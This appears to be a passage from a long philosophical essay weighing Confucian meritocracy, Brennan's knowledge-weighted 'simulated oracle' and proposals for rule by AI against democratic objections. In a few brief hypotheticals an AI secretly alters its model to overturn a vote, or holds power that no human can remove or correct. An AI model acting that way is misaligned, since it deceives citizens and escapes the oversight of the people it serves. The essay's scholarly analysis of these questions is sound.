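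One reply is that willing allegiance is how people respond to good government, not a way of choosing one. Tan, who is critical of Bai's conclusions, agrees that the early texts never considered government by the people. But allegiance is only willing if people can withhold it. In Mencius's time, a farmer who disliked one king could sometimes move to another's lands, which is why kings worried about losing population. Few people today can do anything similar, and their closest substitute is a vote. This supports Bai's elected house and counts against any model without one at the national level. It doesn't count against rule by AI as such, since people could give their allegiance to a humane AI as freely as to a humane king.

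Liang Qichao, a Confucian scholar who died in 1929, thought the lack of rule by the people was the great weakness of Chinese politics. Tang quotes him to show that the demand for political equality also came from inside Confucianism.

Democrats who are not Confucians object more simply that citizens are entitled to equal political standing. Hominh traces Bai's position to Mencius's view that people are equal in moral potential but not in how far they realise it. Tang replies that if many citizens never develop political judgment, the cause may be censorship, poor information or a lack of any real say, and the remedy for these is more democracy. That may be right about some voters, but it doesn't answer Bai's argument from the size of modern states, which would apply even to well-educated citizens with a free press.

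Bai also defends unequal voting power by adapting a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that economic inequalities are just if they benefit the worst-off. Tan objects that Rawls treated the vote as a basic liberty, which no economic gain can justify taking away. Bai could keep the principle without appealing to Rawls, but his defense would then rest entirely on good results, and Patten doubts that he can say which results are good without begging the question. Bai mentions economic growth, but a political system is supposed to settle how much growth is worth compared with other things people want.

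### Whether an AI could be virtuous

Suppose an AI reliably notices what people need, gives it the right weight, and acts on it when nobody is checking. If virtue is a disposition to act well, the AI has it. The best argument for this view is that rulers exist to serve the people. Bai holds that a state's legitimacy lies in this service, and a sound dike protects a farmer equally well whether or not the minister who repaired it ever nursed a dying parent. The AI would also avoid a problem that Han Fei raised against the early Confucians, which is that the family affection supposed to make an official humane also tempts him to favour his relatives. Growing into a role may not require a human body either. Although Zhu discusses AI systems mainly as tools, he suggests that a companion robot could develop virtuous tendencies through daily life with the old person it looks after.

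On the other view, virtue is a form of life. The seed of humaneness is a feeling, so a machine that feels nothing when the child is about to fall has nothing to cultivate, however fast it sends help. Humans learn to care by being helpless and depending on people who could have neglected them, and later by having others depend on them. They have also felt hunger and grief, which may be why they can recognise these in forms that statistics don't record. Confucian rulers are also supposed to lead by example, which is hard to do for people whose temptations they don't share. A magistrate who turns down a bribe he badly needs may shame his colleagues into honesty, but an AI that turns it down gives them no example to follow, because it wasn't tempted.

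Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, makes a similar argument about teachers. A good teacher wins the student's trust, sets an example, and joins in rituals such as eating and singing together after class, so an AI can't replace one. If the Confucian ruler is partly a teacher, the argument extends to government. But Bell allows AI teachers as a second choice where circumstances rule out human ones. This exception extends to government too, because a country where every available official is corrupt is much like a village that can't get a teacher.

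Which view matters for ruling depends on why a ruler's upbringing is important. It may be important because people brought up in this way can be relied on to govern humanely. In that case, upbringing is evidence about a ruler's character, but weak evidence, since many tyrants had loving mothers. Other evidence about an AI's character could in principle replace it, if there were good enough tests.

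Or perhaps the upbringing matters in itself, because being governed by someone who shares your condition is part of living well, even if a machine would govern better. This position is respectable, but it greatly weakens a meritocrat's case against democracy. Patten argues that people may have an interest in how decisions are made, apart from what gets decided, and that Bai either ignores this interest or assumes it away. A Confucian who rejects the better-governing AI accepts that such interests can outweigh results. He can't then dismiss democrats' interest in an equal say because the upper house will get better results.

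### Bell and Wang on machines as slaves

In *Just Hierarchy* (2020), Bell and Wang Pei defend several kinds of inequality, including the authority of able officials over citizens. The last chapter, on humans and machines, is subtitled "On the Need for a Master-Slave Relation", with the machines as the slaves. Bell now credits the chapter to Wang.

Bell and Wang give several reasons why machines should serve humans, besides machines' lack of consciousness and feelings. Marx hoped for a society in which machines did the necessary labour and people were free to develop as they liked, which requires machines that work for us. Confucian ethics adds that technology should help people carry out their roles. A robot that frees a daughter to spend time with her elderly parents is welcome, but one so charming that the parents come to prefer it to her is not. Bell also fears that advanced AI could reverse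 the relationship so that humans serve machines, though he and Wang don't expect this in the short or medium term. For the long term, they want a powerful organisation that represents most people's interests to keep machines under control. In his letter *Daniel A Bell replies*, Bell explains that the ideal would be a worldwide agreement on the limits of AI research, with the Chinese Communist Party as a second best, and only if it is serious about its Marxist values.

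Chen (2021) quotes the same book's test for human rulers: above-average ability, and a willingness to put the community above their private and family interests. A well-aligned AI would seem to meet this test better than any human, since it has no family interests to favor.

The two positions are formally consistent. Bell says the book's main argument is that different principles should govern different social relations, so ability and service can justify power among citizens without justifying the power of machines over citizens. But an able and public-spirited AI in government would be both a ruler and a machine, so its power would be justified under one principle and unjustified under the other. To hold both, Bell and Wang need a reason why being a machine should matter more than ability and public spirit.

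A lack of consciousness doesn't disqualify an AI from ruling. It affects what we owe to machines, but a machine we owe nothing could still run a country well. Legal slavery doesn't rule out high office either, since many of the Ottoman Empire's grand viziers were slaves of the sultan.

The Marxist reason depends on what kind of activity governing is. If it is drudgery that machines should do for us, Marx's ideal supports giving it to them. If it is something free people would want to do for its own sake, machines should not do it, but perhaps a small class of officials should not do it either, since that also deprives everyone else of it.

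A better reason for a meritocrat to reject rule by AI is that it could be dangerous. Chen notes that Bell and Wang accept hierarchies in private life only where roles can shift, because fixed ones become permanent power. An AI that doesn't die might never have to give up its position, so a meritocrat can consistently support rule by able officials but not by able machines. This safety argument would be much weaker if engineers found a reliable way to remove an AI from power. It also applies, less strongly, to any human organisation that nobody can remove, including the party that Bell and Wang would trust to control the machines.

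## Weighting votes by knowledge: Brennan's simulated oracle

Bai and Jiang would give able people a separate house in the legislature, while Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, would change how votes are counted. His 2016 book *Against Democracy* defends epistocracy. One of its proposals, government by simulated oracle, uses a statistical model to estimate what the public would want if it knew more. Everyone still votes, but the model's estimate decides the outcome, so it matters a great deal who or what runs the model.

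### The right to a competent electorate

Brennan's argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) starts from two imagined juries. One convicts a man without listening to the evidence, and the other convicts him because he is a Muslim. He argues that nobody should enforce either verdict, even if the man happens to be guilty. Brennan generalises this into the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, if the people deciding are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decide in an incompetent or unreasonable way. In the book he weakens this to a presumption.

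Governments impose high-stakes decisions by force too, and voters choose governments. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate, and that universal suffrage violates it. He attributes voters' ignorance to weak incentives rather than stupidity. One vote almost never changes the result, so hardly anyone has a good reason to study before voting. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), he points out that you would probably learn some economics if a philanthropist offered you $10 million to pass an introductory course, but not if he offered you a 1 in 100 million chance of winning that money.

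One way to enforce the principle is to restrict voting to people who pass an exam. Another is an "enfranchisement lottery", which picks perhaps 10,000 citizens at random and lets them vote after completing some training. The oracle is more ambitious because it is meant to correct for the whole electorate's ignorance without barring anyone from voting.

### What the oracle computes

In Brennan's proposal, citizens say which candidates and policies they support, give their demographic details, and answer a quiz on simple political facts, such as the current level of unemployment or which party has a majority in Congress. A statistician then estimates what a public with the same demographics would support if everyone had a perfect score. Brennan calls the results "enlightened preferences", and the government acts on them instead of the public's actual preferences.

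Suppose a country votes on one policy, and its electorate consists of two equally large groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are informed | 10% | 50% |
| Support among the uninformed | 60% | 30% |
| Support among the informed | 70% | 40% |

In an ordinary vote, 61% of A and 35% of B support the policy, so it gets 48% and fails. If only informed people vote, five out of six voters come from B, so support falls to 45% and the policy still fails. The oracle's result is calculated by assuming that everyone in each group would vote as its informed members do. Support is then 70% in A, 40% in B and 55% overall, so the policy passes.

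In both groups, support is ten points higher among informed people, but informed people are much more common in B, which dislikes the policy. A vote of the informed alone would therefore mostly reflect B's views. Someone who compared all the informed voters with all the uninformed ones, ignoring the groups, would even conclude that knowledge slightly reduces support, from 49% to 45%. The ordinary vote has the right mix of groups, but 70% of its voters are uninformed. The oracle keeps that mix and estimates how people would vote if they were all informed.

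So the result depends on treating A and B as separate groups. If the statistician leaves group membership out of the model, the oracle's answer drops to 45%.

The oracle's result also depends on few people. In an electorate of 1,000, A has 50 informed members whose answers stand in for all 500, so each counts as ten people, while each informed member of B counts as two. The 700 uninformed voters affect the result only by being counted in their groups. The oracle would still have reported 55% if all of them had opposed the policy, but the policy would have lost if six of A's informed members had switched from support to opposition. The system also rewards lying, since an informed member of B could increase her influence about fivefold by claiming to belong to A.

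More realistic models reduce this problem. If the statistician assumes that knowledge has much the same effect in every group, the answers of uninformed people help to estimate what their group thinks. But that assumption is another choice that the result may depend on.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij gives the most detailed defence of such a system in *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (2022), where he applies it to Brexit. He used a 2017 survey that asked people how they had voted in the referendum and tested their political knowledge. Among the respondents, 49.4% supported Remain. In his main model, he raised everyone's knowledge to the top score while holding their demographic details, party identity and union membership fixed, and Remain's estimated support rose to 54.5%. The estimate was 55.7% when he left out party identity and union membership, and 51.9%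 when he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes to the main model.

All three models favour Remain, and Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging over the reasonable models when people disagree about which to use. But the effect of knowledge was two and a half times as large in one model as in another, and a difference that large could have decided the result in a closer referendum.

There is no neutral way to choose which traits to hold fixed. A model that fixes none describes the average informed person, who may be nothing like you, but one that fixes too many rules out changes that knowledge would have caused. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave authoritarian attitudes out, because he thinks learning about politics early in life affects whether an authoritarian disposition turns into authoritarian opinions. Data can help with this choice, but it also depends on which traits you would have to keep,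 once educated, to still be you.

The survey had six knowledge questions, and Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two for being too easy, so "fully informed" meant a top score on the other four. He defends the short quiz on the grounds that people who know about one area of politics usually know about others. He may be right, but the competence principle requires more than knowledge. Brennan's second jury failed because of its morals, which a quiz about political facts can't measure.

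Judging by past simulations, the oracle would probably leave most election winners unchanged. The political scientist Larry Bartels simulated six American presidential elections with fully informed voters and got the actual winner every time. Similar studies, which Ahlstrom-Vij summarises, found a likely change of outcome in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. Knowledge makes more difference to opinions on particular policies. Scott Althaus, who developed the method for opinion polls, found an average shift of 6.5 percentage points, and the majority or leading opinion changed on nearly half of the questions about governance. The oracle would probably matter most in referendums, where losing voters can see exactly which decision the model overturned.

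Ahlstrom-Vij thinks those voters would have no complaint, because their real preferences are the ones they would have if they were informed. A man might vote to cut immigration only because he wrongly believes this will help the economy, then regret his vote when he learns the truth and say it wasn't what he really wanted. The argument is convincing in his case, but less so for someone who voted Leave because she cares more about national sovereignty than about growth. If informed people with similar demographics mostly chose Remain, the model moves her vote toward Remain, whether they know something she doesn't or just care about other things.

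### Estlund's objection and Brennan's answers

Estlund thinks an epistocracy could make better decisions and still have no right to make them. In *Reply to Commentators* (2009), he requires political justifications to be "acceptable to all qualified points of view", where "qualified" means roughly reasonable. Mistaken views can qualify. But in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he explains that you have no qualified objection to a constitution if your only complaint is that it doesn't make you king. He presents the acceptability requirement as an extension of religious toleration. He gives no general test of which views qualify, and says that people can judge particular cases without one.

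Epistocracy faces two objections, which Landa and Pevnick (2019) call the disagreement objection and the demographic objection. The first is that reasonable people won't agree on who is competent. In Brennan's own example, a voter exam covers economics, but one of the candidates is a serious threat to civil liberties. A reasonable person could think that nobody needs to know economics to vote well in that election.

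The demographic objection is that the knowledgeable may share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. Estlund grants that a population would govern itself more wisely if more of its members were well educated, but it doesn't follow that the educated members of an actual population would govern more wisely than the whole. If the people who sought education were more racist than everyone else, even after their education, their racism could cancel its benefit. Even if a country corrected for race, class and sex, a reasonable citizen might still suspect a bias that nobody had thought to measure.

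Brennan accepts Estlund's requirement, but he has several answers:

1. He denies that he is making experts into bosses. Estlund's target is the inference from knowledge to authority, whereas the competence principle only says that incompetent people should not have power over others.
2. He argues that breaking Estlund's requirement is the lesser injustice. Epistocracy may rest on grounds that some reasonable people reject, but universal suffrage exposes everyone to incompetent rule.
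3. He turns the demographic objection on democracy. Rich, white and employed people vote at higher rates, so actual electorates are skewed too. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), he ranks eight systems by how much extra power they give the advantaged. The oracle does best and the lottery comes next. Ordinary democracy is in the middle, and systems that give knowledgeable people extra votes, or give only them a vote, come last.
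4. He argues that voters mostly don't vote selfishly, so even a skewed electorate wouldn't simply serve itself.

The first answer works better against ruling experts than against Estlund's underlying complaint, because taking power from some people increases everyone else's share. Estlund says that when the law singles out a group for extra power, the others can ask, "why them and not me?" Nobody can ask this about a majority under universal suffrage, because the majority is whoever happened to agree. Everyone takes part in the oracle too, but in the example above each informed member of A counted as ten people, so an uninformed member of A can ask why those 50 people should speak for her.

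The third answer works against anyone who objects to skewed electorates as such. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, Brennan separates that objection from the worry that epistocracy will harm people who are already disadvantaged. The oracle reduces the skew from measured traits like race and income, but not from traits it doesn't measure.

The best criticism of the oracle, from the political scientist Sean Ingham and the philosopher David Wiens, concerns those traits. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, they compare political knowledge to statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at high risk. Similarly, knowledge may improve everyone's judgment, yet knowledgeable people may still judge worse than others if whatever led them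 to acquire it also distorts their judgment. Many people, for example, follow politics because they enjoy the conflict. They learn facts that support their side, and they would do well on the test.

If whatever leads some people to get perfect scores, among those of the same race, sex and income, also affects how they vote, the oracle's estimate wrongly counts its effect as an effect of knowledge. Suppose the informed members of A and B are mostly partisans who supported the policy before they learned anything about it. Then teaching the other voters would change nobody's mind, and the true enlightened figure would be 48%, the same as the ordinary vote. For the policy to pass, knowledge itself has to account for about three of the ten points between informed and uninformed people, and we can't determine from the survey data whether it does.

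Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if the mere possibility of an unknown bias makes a system illegitimate, no electoral system is legitimate, since we can't be certain that any of them tracks the popular will. That is a fair reply to Estlund, who says only that it isn't unreasonable to worry, but it doesn't answer Ingham and Wiens, who name likely sources of bias and don't demand certainty. They claim only that nobody has given a reason to expect epistocratic voters to be more reliable, not that democracy decides better. Without such a reason, there is little point in accepting the oracle's other drawbacks.

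They allow one exception. If officials pick people at random, pay them to attend good training, and then let all of them vote, the voters will differ from the public only in what they have learned. This is close to the lottery as the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra first proposed it. Brennan's version reintroduces the bias by adding an exam at the end, but he could drop the exam.

Estlund's position also has a serious difficulty, which he acknowledges. He must explain why it is so important to satisfy every qualified point of view, many of them mistaken, if doing so leads to much worse and less just decisions. The greater the loss in the quality and justice of decisions, the harder this is to explain, which is why Sean Donahue and others have asked whether such objections could still hold if the ruler were as capable as an AI.

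### When a crowd knows better

A democrat can also deny that there is any loss, because Condorcet's jury theorem holds even for barely competent voters. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each of n voters independently picks it with probability p. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Adding this up for every k greater than n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right.

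With p at 51%, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time. The larger group does better because the correct side's average lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the effect of luck on that lead grows only with the square root. Among 1,001 voters, the average lead is 20 votes, and luck typically moves it by about 32. Among 10,001, the average lead is 200, and luck typically moves it by about 100.

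Voters can average 51% even if only 2% of them know the answer and the rest guess at random. The random guesses roughly cancel out, so the informed few decide the result. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation. Brennan mentions it only briefly, and says that most democratic theorists now think such models don't apply to real democracies. Uninformed voters don't actually guess at random. If they are right 48% of the time instead of 50%, and 2% of voters still know the answer, the majority in a group of 10,001 is right only about 3% of the time.

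Another problem is that voters share sources of opinion. Suppose voters form 101 equal blocs, each of which follows one newspaper, party or preacher and votes as a unit. Each bloc is right 51% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 58% of the time, however many voters there are.

An AI that decided alone would therefore have to be right more than 98% of the time to beat 10,001 independent voters, but only more than 58% of the time to beat the blocs. Real electorates are probably much closer to the blocs. But democrats can also make the blocs more accurate. If each bloc were right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

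An AI could also vote alongside people instead of replacing them. If everyone's errors are independent, the most accurate rule weights each voter by the logarithm of their odds of being right. An AI that is right 90% of the time should then get about 55 times the weight of a person who is right 51% of the time. Those 55 votes would seldom matter among 10,001 independent voters, but if people voted in 101 like-minded blocs, the AI would have the weight of 55 blocs and would win unless nearly four-fifths of the blocs voted against it. So even the mathematics of crowds, which democrats use against epistocracy, supports something close to AI rule if people's opinions are sufficiently alike.

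Aristotle saw a version of this, as Estlund explains. He thought that even the wisest person would usually decide better together with the next wisest. But he allowed that someone might be so much wiser that consulting others would gain nothing, and he thought such a person ought to rule.

None of these calculations shows that an AI is right 90% of the time about politics. Measuring that would require a list of correct political answers, and people disagree about what should be on it.

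### An AI as the oracle

A statistician could run Brennan's oracle without AI, but an AI could make it much better. Ahlstrom-Vij wants to replace the ballot with long interviews, so that voters can explain what they want and feel heard. An AI could interview a whole country. It could also teach randomly chosen citizens about an issue and measure how their opinions change. This would deal with the hidden traits that worry Ingham and Wiens, provided that the people chosen took part. Althaus doubts that a few days of good information can turn someone into an informed citizen, but an AI tutor could spend months teaching them.

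The better oracle is harder to check. Brennan would publish the raw data so that newspapers and political scientists could redo the calculation. Ahlstrom-Vij's Brexit model estimates 67 numbers, and a competent graduate student could rerun it in an afternoon. If an AI predicts each citizen's enlightened vote from a two-hour conversation, outsiders would need the conversations to check its predictions, and publishing those would end the secret ballot. Even in the simple example, an AI that secretly left group membership out of the model would change the result from 55% to 45% and defeat the policy without altering any votes.

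The AI would also know far more than any quiz covers. If "fully informed" comes to mean knowing what the AI knows, the oracle will estimate what citizens would choose if they believed everything the AI believes. Their values would still affect the result, but the AI's judgment would settle every question of fact. The system is an algocracy if people choose the test and the variables in advance and the AI only does the calculations, and people then remain responsible for the assumptions. If the AI chooses the test and the variables and its answer is binding, the system is AI rule, even though citizens are still polled.

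Voters could perhaps choose the model's assumptions. Brennan suggests letting them pick the knowledge test democratically, since it is easier to say what a good voter should know than to have a sound view on trade. But it isn't easy to say whether a model should hold party identity fixed, and every party would work out before the vote which answer helped it.

### An AI for every voter

The oracle corrects for ignorance after people vote, whereas the political economist Andrew Hall would rather use AI to reduce it beforehand. In *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026), he compares AI to the printing press, which made information cheap. AI can also find, analyse and explain information. He wants tools that help citizens and their representatives see political trade-offs, and AI delegates that follow council meetings and flag decisions that affect the people they work for. He doesn't expect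 any of this to settle conflicts between values.

If it worked, the case for epistocracy would be weaker. Suppose AI raised the informed share to 90% in both groups of the example, and knowledge had the effect that the oracle assumes. The ordinary vote would then give 54%, and the oracle would add only one point. The competence principle would disqualify hardly anyone. It wouldn't put the AI in charge either, because it only excludes incompetent rulers, and competent voters don't become incompetent because an AI is cleverer than they are. But Brennan also says that the interesting question is which system would work best. By that standard, he would have to compare the informed voters with the AI that informed them.

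It is less clear whether AI does inform voters. Hall cites a study of American newspapers by Snyder and Strömberg, in which people who got more coverage of their representatives knew more about them and voted less along party lines. His recent findings about AI are less encouraging. AI models favour some political views over others on contested issues, although Americans say they would prefer less slanted answers. In Japan, models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they had access to much of the party's website but very little from established newspapers. When Hall had an AI recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals, its advice matched that of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed it.

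These findings concern the quality of AI's advice, not what voters learn from it. Hall thinks the problems can be solved, and that seems right for the Japanese case, since newspapers could be paid to let AI models read them. Voters' lack of interest may be harder to fix. AI makes learning easier, but a single vote is still almost worthless to the person who casts it. Ingham and Wiens point out that almost everyone in an established democracy can already look up the candidates' positions, but few people do. The most eager users of a political AI may be partisans looking for better arguments.

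But a voter may not have to learn much to vote competently. Brennan describes Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister supports some of them. He grants that this might make Sally a competent voter, even though she would fail the exam. A voter who follows a reliable AI is in a similar position. The oracle would class that voter as uninformed and adjust her vote, possibly for the worse.

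But millions of Sallys who all followed the same sister would vote as a single bloc. If every voter follows one AI that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time, no matter how many people vote. If voters divide evenly among three such AIs with independent errors, the majority is right about 90% of the time, though AIs that learned from much the same text probably share many mistakes. As long as voters all follow one AI, they get the same decisions they would get under its rule, but they can ignore its advice at the next election.

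## AI epistocracy: which objections to rule by the wise survive

Under AI epistocracy, an AI makes decisions that bind everyone, unlike advice, which a voter can ignore. The justification is that the AI is more likely to be right than any human or group of humans. Philosophers use this case as a thought experiment because, when people object to rule by human experts, it is hard to tell whether they object to rule by the wise or just distrust the experts, who may be self-interested or less wise than they think. Imagining an AI without these faults in the experts' place lets us see which objections remain.

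### Lechterman's algocrat

Two milder proposals that Lechterman discusses help explain his algocrat. The physicist César Hidalgo would give every citizen a bot trained on that citizen's opinions, and the bots would negotiate legislation with one another. The author Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy", in which a central system infers people's preferences from their travel, purchases and online activity. Both systems mostly take people's preferences as given. But a man who scrolls through bad news every night may not want a government that gives him more of it, and a man who wants to see his neighbours abused shouldn't get his way even if he really does want it.

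The algocrat would have the same data and would judge for itself which preferences are relevant, which deserve no weight, and how to resolve conflicts between them fairly. Lechterman also expects it to correct for the biases in what it reads, because it will have read critics of those biases too. That seems optimistic, since someone can read both sides of an argument and still not know which to believe, and the algocrat's sense of who is right would also come from its training. But the thought experiment assumes that it judges well.

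If it does, instrumentalists are obliged to install it, as Lechterman argues, because keeping democracy would mean accepting injustices that we could have prevented.

An instrumentalist can still reject rule by AI for a long time, because results in the distant future also matter. Suppose a democracy produces 100 units of good government a year. The algocrat produces 120, but each year it has a 1% chance of failing permanently and producing nothing from then on. The algocrat does better at first, but within 40 years its expected total falls behind the democracy's. Democracies collapse too, so the comparison depends on the difference in risk. A trial period would reveal little about that difference, since even an AI with a 3% chance of failing each year would more likely than not get through 20 years without failing. This doesn't refute Lechterman's conclusion, since he claims only that the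 obligation arises once engineers have overcome such problems, but it makes that condition very demanding.

### Equality under a ruler who isn't a person

Non-instrumentalists would reply that a society of equals needs equal political power, because giving some people more implies that they are wiser or worthier of consideration than the rest. Lechterman doubts that this defence works against the algocrat. Nobody would dispute its intellectual superiority, and it isn't a human being with whom we have social relations. Unlike dictators and plutocrats, it wouldn't live among us and expect privileges. No citizen would have any political power, so citizens would still be equal to one another in that respect.

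It can't matter much that the algocrat lives elsewhere, since a province is subordinate to its emperor even if he never visits and asks for nothing. It matters more whether the AI is *someone*. People on a flood plain have to arrange their lives around the river, but the river isn't their social superior. If the AI is like the river in this respect, Lechterman is right. But if it has its own point of view and commands us, it looks much more like a king, and Kolodny's complaint about superior power applies to it. This is especially awkward for Confucian meritocrats, because the more an AI has the feelings and relationships that they think virtue requires, the harder it is to deny that it would rank above us.

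The people who train and oversee the AI are a bigger problem for Lechterman's argument. Someone trains it, and someone has to be able to correct or replace it if it goes wrong. If a small group has that power, the equality objection applies to the group. If all citizens share the power equally, for example by voting, then the AI rules only as long as a democracy lets it. So the algocrat completely escapes the equality objection only in the version an instrumentalist should fear most, where no human can control it.

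A related worry is about self-respect. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* connects self-respect with seeing yourself as a source of valid claims, and argues that blind deference to a superintelligent agent would undermine this. Chess players have kept their self-respect even though computers beat all of them, but a chess computer doesn't decide whether your wishes count, as an AI ruler would. The paper would allow AI to help people discover what they collectively think, as long as the AI's conclusions aren't binding.

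People might also object to AI rule in itself for reasons other than equality. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), which is about who should choose the values of AI systems, separates complaints about an epistocracy's consequences from the complaint that it amounts to "value imposition" or "domination". Political philosophers often understand domination as living at the mercy of a power you can't control, however well it treats you, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. This objection doesn't depend on the ruler's social rank, and it applies to an AI that citizens can't remove, no matter how good its decisions are.

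### Sætra's decision box

The algocrat decides both what a society should aim for and how to get there. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, would give AI only the second job. In a technocracy, as Sætra uses the word, scientific and technical experts have the authority to make policy, but citizens or politicians choose the goals. The argument for letting AI replace these experts has three premises:

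1. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. It should then carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and carrying out the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic questions.

The third premise was speculative in 2020, and Sætra doesn't defend it at length. Instead he asks us to imagine a society with a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes in goals and constraints and produces policies. Rigorous tests show that its policies are much better than those of human experts, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it arrives at them. He asks whether the society should use it.

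He considers five political harms that might count against doing so, and replies to each:

1. People may need politics in order to live well, as Aristotle thought. Sætra answers that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that most citizens take little part in politics anyway.
2. People may not regard a government as legitimate unless they participate in it. But they could still debate the society's basic values, which may be easier to follow than the details of policy. He also mentions WeBuildAI, a project in which people affected by a food-donation service helped design its algorithm. The service became more efficient, and people thought it was fairer.
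3. Computers perhaps shouldn't make decisions that affect people's wellbeing, because they aren't moral agents. Sætra thinks this would rule out far too much, including brake assistance in cars. And if a machine can't be moral, it can't be immoral or corrupt either.
4. Citizens wouldn't understand the AI's reasoning. They often don't understand the reasoning of human experts, he replies, and can judge both by results.
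5. It may be unclear who is responsible. He suggests holding the producers liable, or appointing a human council to supervise the AI.

The second objection is about whether people *will* regard the government as legitimate, so answering it doesn't show that the AI would have a moral right to rule. The brake comparison helps against a blanket ban on machines making decisions, but it is weaker support for AI government, because a driver chose to buy the car and its brakes don't set his taxes. Even if a machine can't be immoral, it can still do terrible things. Sætra accepts that someone must answer for them, which is why he thinks the third objection is really about accountability.

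He also says AI rule must include backup systems and ways for humans to intervene, partly because an AI trained in normal times can perform badly in a crisis, as many machine-learning models did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Humans must also keep democratic control over society's values and direction. He adds that real AI has makers, many of whom want to maximise profit, so putting it in power partly puts them in power. If the box really had come from nowhere, he thinks no particular group would have reason to object to its rule.

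The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose citizens tell the AI that they value both prosperity and equality. One tax plan would raise average income by 3% and leave inequality unchanged, while another would raise average income by 1% and cut inequality by a tenth. The values the citizens stated don't determine which plan is better. If the citizens have to say how much equality is worth in each such case, they are making policy again, with the AI as an adviser. If the AI decides, it is choosing their values as well as carrying them out. Sætra grants that technical questions are political too, so he would probably accept that choosing values and carrying them out can't be sharply separated. But a democracy that wanted to leave the choice of values to its citizens would have to keep much more of its ordinary politics than the second premise suggests.

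Sætra has since sounded more cautious. In the Pondering AI interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he said that democracies always contain some technocracy but should be wary of going "all out". According to a University of Oslo lecture announcement, he argues that we might need new and stronger defences of human involvement in politics if it really matters to us.

### The familiar objections to epistocracy

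In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Sean Donahue, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply when the ruler is an AI, but that epistocracy is still wrong for another reason. He is right about several of the familiar objections, but others are harder to dismiss.

The objection that crowds decide better than experts is the easiest to answer, because the AI is defined as deciding better than any crowd. A similar objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that no small group could ever collect the knowledge that individuals have about their own affairs. An AI might collect much more of it. Where it couldn't, the correct decision would often be to leave people and markets alone, and an AI that usually decides correctly would usually do that.

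Estlund's objection to giving some voters more power, "why them and not me?", is also much weaker against AI epistocracy. No citizen gets more power than another, so nobody has to accept that their neighbours are better judges of politics.

The demographic objection partly survives. An AI ruler belongs to no race or class, so nobody can complain that it over-represents the advantaged. But the worry that epistocracy will harm already disadvantaged people is a prediction about outcomes, and an AI's greater overall accuracy doesn't refute it. Suppose a democracy makes the right decision 80% of the time for every group. An AI is right 98% of the time in most cases, but only 68% of the time in the tenth of cases that mainly affect some minority. The AI is right 95% of the time overall, so it qualifies as an epistocrat, yet the minority would be better off under democracy. To answer this worry,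 the AI would have to make better decisions for each group, not just on average.

Another objection is that reasonable people won't agree on who is wise. A record of accurate forecasts could bring them to agree that the AI understands the facts, but it couldn't show that the AI cares about the right things. A devout citizen might grant that the AI understands economics better than anyone and still deny that a machine can have moral insight. Estlund would count that as a reason against the AI's rule if the citizen's view is reasonable. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* similarly holds that government by AI could bring unprecedented justice and wellbeing, but only if everyone affected has good reason to accept what the AI decides.

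### A people's moral record

Donahue calls his own argument the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. He claims that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. One way to fill in the reasoning is this:

1. It is valuable for a people to have done admirable things together, such as ending an injustice or taking in refugees.
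2. A good outcome is a people's achievement only if their own judgment and effort brought it about, and they could have chosen worse.
3. Under epistocracy, good political outcomes come from the judgment of whoever is wisest.
4. So those outcomes don't add to the people's record, however good they are.

The first premise is more plausible than it may sound. People in colonies have often wanted to govern themselves even when they expected the empire to run the railways better, partly because they wanted their country's successes to be their own. Donahue cites work on national self-determination by the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz.

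Most objections to AI rule get weaker as the AI gets better, but this one doesn't, because an AI that makes every important decision correctly leaves the people nothing important to get right themselves. This is presumably why Donahue thinks the objection should guide our use of technology in politics however good the technology becomes at finding correct answers.

It's less obvious that voting by millions of people can be an achievement, given how little each vote matters and how little many voters know. But a group can achieve something that none of its members achieves alone, as an orchestra does. In 2015, after a long public debate, 62% of Irish voters chose to allow same-sex marriage. If any vote is a people's moral achievement, that one is, although it's odd to credit the 38% who voted against it. The case is much weaker for an election in which most people vote for the party their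 parents voted for. And if the right side wins only because uninformed votes happen to cancel out, the few voters who knew the answer deserve nearly all the credit. Donahue can reply that a people needs only the *opportunity* to achieve things, which democracy offers even to peoples who waste it.

His claim that *no* form of epistocracy offers it is probably too strong. Until the mid-twentieth century, graduates of British universities had an extra vote to elect separate university members of Parliament. The Parliament that created the National Health Service was elected under this very mild epistocracy, and it would be strange to deny for that reason that the health service was a British achievement. A people seems to lose its record gradually, as its own judgment has less effect on what happens. The objection is therefore strongest against AI rule, where the people's judgment has the least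 effect.

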